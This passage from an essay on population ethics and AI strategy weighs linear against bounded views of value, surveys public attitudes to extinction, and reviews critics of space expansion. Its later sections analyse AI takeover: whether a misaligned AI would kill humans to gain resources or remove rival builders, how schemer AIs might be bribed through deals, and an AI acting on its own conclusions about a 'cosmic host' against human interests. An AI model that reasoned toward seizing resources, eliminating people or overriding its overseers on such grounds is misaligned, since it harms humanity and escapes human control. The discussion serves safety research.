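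The choice between the two kinds of view therefore matters greatly for AI strategy. For someone who values total welfare linearly, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by 1 in 500 million. In Bostrom's model of existing people's interests, without discounting, the same delay is worthwhile only if it eliminates a risk of about 21%, because more than a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait.

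### Public views of extinction

How much people care about humanity's future, apart from the people a catastrophe would kill, is partly an empirical question. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then judged whether the step from the first to the second or from the second to the third was worse. The first step adds far more deaths, but only the second ends humanity's future. The study counted anyone who judged the second step worse as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

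The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Some participants read versions in which the victims were zebras or the catastrophe caused sterility instead of death. Another version included a reminder of the long-term consequences, and in the last, survivors would have a very long future, better than today in every way. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

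| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

In the two public samples, all differences from the original version were statistically significant except for sterility in the US. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long term unless prompted to consider it. They cautioned that the unprompted answers may not be people's considered views.

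No later study seems to have repeated this comparison. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked the simpler question of whether extinction within a century would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said yes. But Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's top priority. A short course in expected value reasoning did not change people's priorities.

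There is also some evidence that the person-affecting view is not common sense. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants, people thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones.

None of these studies tests the linear view. A linear valuer could easily judge that losing a flourishing future is worse than billions of deaths, but so could someone who thinks one flourishing solar system achieves 80% of all possible value. An experiment on linearity would have to vary the size of the future and hold its quality fixed. Even then, it would measure only people's opinions, and those who gave the same answer for every size might do so because nobody can picture 10²² star systems.

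The surveys are more useful as evidence about what existing people want. An AI developer who claims to act on their behalf can't assume they would trade humanity's survival for longer lives. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' research named the loss of human progress and the duty to protect future generations as two of the strongest reasons extinction would be bad.

### Suffering-focused views

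Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and some give no weight to creating happiness. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) notes that few people would accept $100 if it meant someone would be tortured for an hour. Vinding asks how they can then defend refusing to give up $100 to prevent an hour of torture, since the outcomes are practically identical. One answer is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The gain in the example is also trivial, so the example can't show that no amount of happiness would outweigh the suffering.

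Other views lead less directly to a similar position. Knutsson and Vinding point out that someone might believe that adding beings does not make the world better, and that well-being is the absence of bad experiences. Together with other common ethical beliefs, these views tend to make reducing suffering the priority. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the public's tendency to weigh misery somewhat more than happiness already supports a focus on preventing futures with vast numbers of miserable beings.

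Expansion could cause suffering in several ways. Brian Tomasik, in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), worries that settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, run simulations containing minds that suffer, or use computer processes as tools even though those processes can suffer. He thinks colonization would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), argues that settlers would diverge into different species and cultures with conflicting interests. Vast distances would make it hard to build trust or enforce peace, and each group would have reason to fear the others' weapons. Torres expects constant insecurity and catastrophic wars.

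Many people who hold these views agree that value scales with resources, but they expect the total to be negative. Suppose a fraction s of a civilization's experience is suffering, the rest is equally intense happiness, and each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness. The total is positive only if s is below 1/(1 + w). Making the civilization a billion times larger with the same s multiplies the total by a billion, whether it is positive or negative. If only suffering counts, any expansion that creates suffering makes things worse unless it prevents at least as much elsewhere.

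In draft work that takes account of moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. On the formula above, expansion would be good if suffering made up less than 20% of experience at a weight of 4, or less than 9% at a weight of 10. He expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods. He also notes that reducing the risk of astronomical suffering has proved so difficult that many who work on it describe themselves as "clueless". He therefore suspects that work on capturing the upside generally has higher priority, although he is far from certain.

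That reply depends on the weight given to suffering as well as the forecast. If dystopia contained as much suffering as the best future contains happiness, MacAskill's range would include values above and below 6.5, the ratio above which a linear valuer should prefer Forethought's safety-focused option. Someone convinced that extreme suffering always outweighs happiness has no reason to accept a range that averages over other views.

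Suffering-focused views make it less obvious that lowering extinction risk is good, but they don't imply that AI takeover would be better. An AI that replaced humanity could also expand, fight rivals and create minds that suffer. These views instead favour work on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems and on protecting digital minds. Tomasik recommends a compromise in which people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue space settlement in return for stronger safeguards against suffering.

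### Sceptics of space expansion

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the security case against settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that space technology has already made the world more dangerous, because ballistic missiles travel through space and can deliver nuclear weapons within minutes. He thinks large-scale settlement would add new dangers, because technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, and independent colonies might become hostile to Earth. He would give up large-scale colonization and limit activity in space mainly to uses that help protect Earth and keep peace on it.

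Kelly and Zach Weinersmith focus more on practical obstacles. In *A City on Mars* (2023), they point out that nobody knows whether people can safely conceive and raise children in low gravity, or how to keep a large closed ecosystem running. They also argue that even a badly damaged Earth would be far easier to live on than Mars, and that a scramble for the few good sites on the Moon could cause conflict. They recommend doing the biology, engineering and law first and attempting settlement later, on a large scale.

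Someone who thinks value is linear in resources can accept most of this, because on Toby Ord's figures waiting a century would lose only about 2 in every 100 million reachable galaxies. The medical problems apply mainly to human bodies, so they don't rule out the self-replicating probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, or settlement by digital minds.

The disagreement is over whether to give up expansion permanently. If settlement carried a 90% risk of extinction however long people prepared, Deudney's advice would look sensible to almost anyone who values a flourishing Earth. But someone who thinks value is linear in resources, and who expected success to bring a good future across many galaxies, would still have to favour the attempt. Evidence about asteroids and radiation cannot show that staying home loses almost nothing. Deudney would also need a claim about value, such as a low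 ceiling on it or a person-affecting view.

These arguments do support reaching an agreement on space settlement before advanced AI makes settlement cheap. Such an agreement could keep AI systems from launching self-replicating probes on their own authority, and could require governments to decide who controls weapons and territory in space before settlement begins. If the agreement expired or allowed for revision, someone who thinks value is linear in resources would lose very little by it.

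### TESCREAL and criticism of the movement

Other critics focus on the people who promote cosmic ambitions. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements variously hope to enhance human beings, build superintelligent machines, settle space or shape the far future. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, funders and ideas, and inherited their ideal of a perfected humanity from twentieth-century eugenics. They blame this ideology for much of the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. They argue that the race harms marginalised people and concentrates power while its proponents promise utopia.

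The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* also emphasises wealth and power, noting interest from the billionaires Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. It quotes Torres calling longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology", because people could use the prospect of near-infinite future value to rationalise terrible acts in the present. It also cites Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, in which he found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries drive more innovation.

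In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that technology billionaires like these visions because they turn every problem into a technical one and present endless growth as a moral duty. Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, also considers many of them physically implausible. He is right that exponential growth can't last. If humanity's power use grew by 3% a year, it would exceed the output of every star in the affectable universe in about 2,600 years, when the fastest ships would still be inside the Milky Way. But the linear view doesn't require any particular rate of growth, since a civilization could use its resources slowly over billions of years.

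Defenders object that the label joins groups that disagree. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, replying in 2023 to earlier uses of the acronym, compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it ignores the left-wing strands of transhumanism. Effective accelerationists and many longtermists both think on a cosmic scale, but they disagree even about how fast to develop AI. Gebru and Torres can answer that movements with a common history often quarrel, so disagreement alone does not refute their account.

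If their history is right, it gives people reason to check longtermist arguments for self-interest and inherited prejudice, but it can't show whether value is bounded or linear. If belief in astronomical stakes reliably leads powerful people to excuse harm, that is a strong reason to limit their power and to insist on rights that no calculation can override. Someone who thinks value is linear should accept this reason too, since reckless or self-serving leaders could ruin the long-term future.

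Beckstead's example comes closer to an objection to linear value itself, because its unwelcome conclusion follows partly from giving enormous weight to the far future. But the conclusion also depends on the empirical premise that saving lives in rich countries does more for the long run, and on letting that benefit outweigh fairness to the poor. A critic could reject either and still accept that value is linear in resources.

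Gebru and Torres recommend abandoning the attempt to build general AI systems and instead building narrow ones with a defined purpose, which engineers can test against a clear specification. They argue from present harms and ordinary engineering standards, so their case doesn't require any view about the value of distant galaxies.

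## Whether an AI's goals could be met with limited resources

How many resources an agent wants is a separate question from how much value those resources could support. An AI might want every reachable galaxy for some worthless purpose, or it might stop at one star even though the next star could support billions of good lives. Whether people could share the universe with an AI depends on what it wants.

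Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, distinguishes resource-satiable goals from resource-hungry ones. An agent can almost fully meet a resource-satiable goal with a small share of the available resources, whereas an agent with a resource-hungry goal continues to have strong reason to get more. Bostrom's example is a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. Both options offer one galaxy on average, so an agent that values galaxies linearly is indifferent. Bostrom thinks humans would much prefer the certain galaxy, and infers that human values are quite satiable.

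In the example, preferring the certain galaxy to the gamble shows that the agent's returns diminish, but its goal is satiable only if they diminish fast. Suppose its satisfaction grows with the square root of the number of galaxies. It would value the certain galaxy ten times as much as the gamble, yet one galaxy would give it less than a hundred-thousandth of the satisfaction it would get from all 20 billion within reach.

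As people get richer, their desires may also become harder to satisfy with limited resources. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they satisfy their cheap desires first and spend what is left on those whose returns diminish most slowly. Some of these desires would be altruistic, while others might include thousands of extra years of bliss or owning galaxies as collector's items. A civilization of people with mostly modest wants could therefore still compete for all the available galaxies.

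Bargaining shows the difference between satiable goals and goals with merely diminishing returns. Suppose an AI can either accept a guaranteed 1% of all resources or try to take everything, with a 50% chance of success and nothing if it fails. The table shows how three AIs would score these options, where s is the share of resources each AI ends up with.

| Value of a share s | Guaranteed 1% | 50% chance of everything |
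|---|---|---|
| Linear: s | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Square root: √s | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Satiable: s/(s + 0.0001) | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Of the three AIs, only the satiable one would accept an offer of 1% of the universe, and it would accept as little as about one part in 10,000. The AI whose utility grows with the square root of its resources would need at least a quarter of the universe, and the AI whose utility grows linearly would need at least half.

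But the satiable AI also tries to take everything once its chance of success passes about 99%. It would take the rest if it could do so without risk, because a score of 0.9999 is better than 0.99. Satiability makes an AI reluctant to take risks, so it protects people only while taking their resources is risky.

### Whether a misaligned AI would spare humanity

Some effective accelerationists argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in 2024 with *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for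 $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can afford to give that much, but this doesn't give him a reason to do so, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of the AI.

Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the weaker country's labour may still be worth less than its land. Horses could still do some work after cars arrived, but that work did not always cover the cost of their hay. A superintelligence could probably produce more with Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange for it.

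He also doubts that AI companies will build AIs with modest goals. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. A satisficing AI, which seeks only a good enough result, might find that the easiest way to get one is to build a successor that maximises. And if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, at least one of them will probably always benefit from a little more energy.

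That last argument is persuasive about resources an AI can take freely, but less so about those it would have to fight for. Suppose we give the satiable AI in the table an additional, linear goal, weighted so that owning everything would add half as much to its combined score through the linear goal as through the satiable one. The combined score is about 0.995 for the guaranteed 1% and 0.75 for the gamble, so the AI still takes the deal.

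Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives a motive besides energy in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. An AI with satiable goals would still have this motive. If the satiable AI in the table already holds 1% of all resources, taking the other 99% adds 0.0098 to its score, while increasing its chance of keeping what it has by one percentage point adds 0.0099 to its expected score. It would therefore have about as much reason to eliminate a 1% threat from humans as to seize the rest of the universe.

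The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. He thinks the main drawback of sparing people, for the AI, is the delay from keeping Earth habitable during rapid industrial growth, and he guesses that this delay is closer to a month than a year. On Toby Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about 1 part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies, which is within Christiano's range.

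Sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources that even a faint preference for or against their survival could decide whether it does so. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would happily spend more than that on helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with him, responded to the point about rival AIs by arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping that human alive.

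Soares replied that he was describing an AI with no concern for people. He thinks that giving an AI even slight concern of the right sort is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that cared a little about something like humans might also replace them with a version it liked better, much as people who preserve a wilderness may alter it to suit their tastes. In the forum discussion of *The Sun is big*, one commenter pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, and others answered that he chooses the causes. Another commenter worried that slight concern could lead to fates worse than death, which hopeful estimates of survival tend to leave out.

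In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at around 25%. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward them for it. But a slight motive might not be enough if the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to acting on it. It would also do little to prevent killing during the takeover, when deaths might help an AI win. Greenblatt describes the estimates as very speculative, and nobody has a way to test them.

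The worth of survival under these conditions depends on whether value is linear in resources. If an AI leaves humanity a flourishing solar system and uses everything else for something worthless, the outcome is barely better than extinction on the linear view, but it achieves most of what matters on some bounded views. Soares considers the fate of a few surviving humans minor compared with the loss of the cosmic endowment, while Shulman replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. Making a misaligned AI slightly kind could be an excellent fallback for someone with a bounded view, but it would do almost nothing for a linear valuer who cares only about total value, unless the AI also used the other galaxies well.

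### Risk-averse AIs and deals

If satiable AIs will settle for little, developers could try to make AIs satiable, as Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Developers would still aim for fully aligned AI, but would also train it to get rapidly diminishing value from money, computing power and other resources. If alignment failed, they could then pay the AI to cooperate.

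Their main example is an AI that values wealth of w dollars at

1 − e^(−0.01w).

The AI gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will honour a promise to pay x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which takes a payment of about $394. Spread over time, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. A linear AI with the same doubts would demand 98% of the universe.

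The training doesn't have to be precise. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient 10,000 times smaller would be almost risk-neutral about a $1,000 bet, but it would still accept $3.94 million. That is about $1,000 a day, probably far less than a superintelligence's work would be worth. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to cooperating for a 51% chance of $394.

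Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that no payment will deter an AI that is more confident its rebellion would succeed than that it would be paid. They want to make deals before AIs become that powerful, paying earlier AIs to reveal their misalignment or help align their successors. Whether this reduces the danger or only postpones it depends on how much developers learn in the meantime. If an AI needs only a few hundred dollars, others can also afford to bribe it, so a rival with a more credible offer could turn it against its developer.

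The proposal also depends on an AI that learned to be cautious with small bets staying cautious when the stakes are as large as possible. Developers can check whether an AI prefers a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100, but they can't safely test it with a real chance to control the universe's resources. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training an AI's general character can make it more risk-averse, even if it hasn't practised on questions in the test's format. Statements of what the AI is like worked better than procedures for it to follow. The paper also reports evidence that the training changed other behaviour relevant to safety, so developers may not be able to make an AI more risk-averse without changing it in other ways.

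The developer also has to make its promise believable. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a deal in which an AI that might be hiding misaligned goals helps make later AIs safe. In return, the developer donates money to a foundation that will promote the AI's interests, and trains the AI on documents about the deal. Redwood Research treats credible commitment as a fundamental difficulty. The AI would be relying on documents chosen by the developer, whose honesty is in question, and would have little reason to believe such promises until developers had a record of keeping them.

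### Trade and threats between value systems

Bargains between satiable and resource-hungry parties can be very good for both, because each gives up what it values least. If the satiable AI in the earlier table takes 1% of all resources and a linear civilization takes 99%, both score 0.99. If they instead fight for everything with even odds, each has an expected score of about 0.5.

Forethought describes the same opportunity among people. Those who think common-sense utopia achieves nearly all possible value could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy, giving up one in 20 billion. Superintelligent AI might make such agreements easier by finding the best terms and making contracts that neither side could break.

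Two groups with linear values have much less to gain from trading with each other. If they value different uses of the same matter, splitting the universe equally gives each 0.5, no better than an even gamble for all of it. They could do better by creating something that both value highly, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But Forethought doubts that this will often work, because the most efficient way to produce bliss is unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce wisdom. Having similar values does not necessarily help, since two people who want to fill the universe with worshippers of different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

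The share of resources that a linear moral view holds before trading starts is therefore crucial. Suppose one person in a million holds the correct linear view and is motivated to act on it. Forethought guesses that among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind, including selfish ones, about one in 100,000 would be such a person. If resources were divided in proportion and nobody found a shared use for them, the future would achieve about 1/100,000 of its attainable value on that view.

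Threats could undo the gains from trade even for views that are easy to satisfy. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If the animal lover refuses, the animals may suffer. Even if the threats succeed and nobody carries them out, people with good values may lose most of what they own.

If people do carry out threats, the damage depends on how a view combines goods and bads. On a bounded view that subtracts bads from goods, the future could still be mostly great, provided that bads don't weigh much more heavily than goods. On a view with separate ceilings for goods and bads, threats that used only a small fraction of resources could leave the future no better than extinction. If people could prevent destructive threats, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly great future on every bounded view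 it considers. Linear views are the only ones on which the future would probably still fall short.

Forethought therefore recommends making substantial sacrifices to prevent threats, and giving a small share of resources to views that can be satisfied with little, though it says it has not studied threats in depth. Even without threats, institutions could block good trades, for example if a few people held all the power or a majority banned things that only a minority valued. The timing of a settlement also matters, because people who would happily accept modest goods today may want a share of everything once they are rich.

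### Deference to a cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* applies similar reasoning to beings humanity has never met. His first premise is that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilizations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. If the universe is infinite, it almost certainly contains many advanced civilizations, although they may be too far away to reach us.

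The next premise is that the host may have norms. Advanced civilizations might come to share values as they mature, or they might cooperate by predicting one another's choices. They could also influence places they can't physically reach. If a distant civilization predicts how we will behave and treats the things we care about accordingly, we have a reason to consider its wishes.

Bostrom argues that we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. He compares humanity to a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. The passenger may be strong enough to shut it, but still ought to consider their wishes. The host might also know more about morality than we do. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good "cosmic citizen" that is modest, cooperative and respectful of the host's norms.

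This conclusion is compatible with linear value. A linear valuer may be right that twice as many flourishing galaxies would be twice as good, just as the passenger may be right that the compartment would be better with the window shut, but being right doesn't settle who is entitled to decide. Bostrom suggests that cosmic norms might allow each civilization some resources for its own purposes, and he warns that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong. A linear valuer could even defer for the sake of total value, if other civilizations reward restraint by producing more of what it cares about.

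Resource-satiable goals would make an AI a better citizen, and Bostrom thinks it might be technically easier to give an AI such a goal than to align it fully with human wishes. He expects the host to care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it wants. If misaligned AIs tend to be resource-hungry, the host might therefore want us to solve alignment. But if alignment failures everywhere produce AIs with the same goal, and those AIs make up most of the host, the host might prefer that we fail.

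Bostrom is more favourable to short pauses than to open-ended ones, as he is in his later model of the best time to launch superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety measures, and competitors will catch up if it waits too long. In the other, governments impose a worldwide moratorium, and the political forces behind it may grow stronger while it lasts. He thinks the host would probably mind the second pause more, because it is more likely to end with nobody ever building superintelligence. This assumes the host wants another superintelligence, which Bostrom thinks plausible only if the new one is likely to behave well.

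Nobody knows what the norms are, or whether they exist. Bostrom grants that people often don't know what the norms require. In his examples, the host might give each civilization an equal say, allocate influence by available energy, or favour whoever arrived first. These rules would entitle humanity to very different shares of the universe. The host might even want new civilizations to expand as fast as possible, and then deferring to it would mean doing much the same thing as maximising.

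Bostrom replies that a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out the norms, and that we could keep resources available until it does. Keeping resources available is sensible, and a linear valuer would lose little by waiting because delay puts so few galaxies out of reach. Building an AI that acts on its own conclusions about the host is much riskier. In Bostrom's extreme case, the AI would shut itself down if it judged that the host would prefer it not to exist. An AI that reasoned badly about the host could likewise sacrifice humanity's interests to what it thought the host wanted, and people would have no independent way to check its reasoning.
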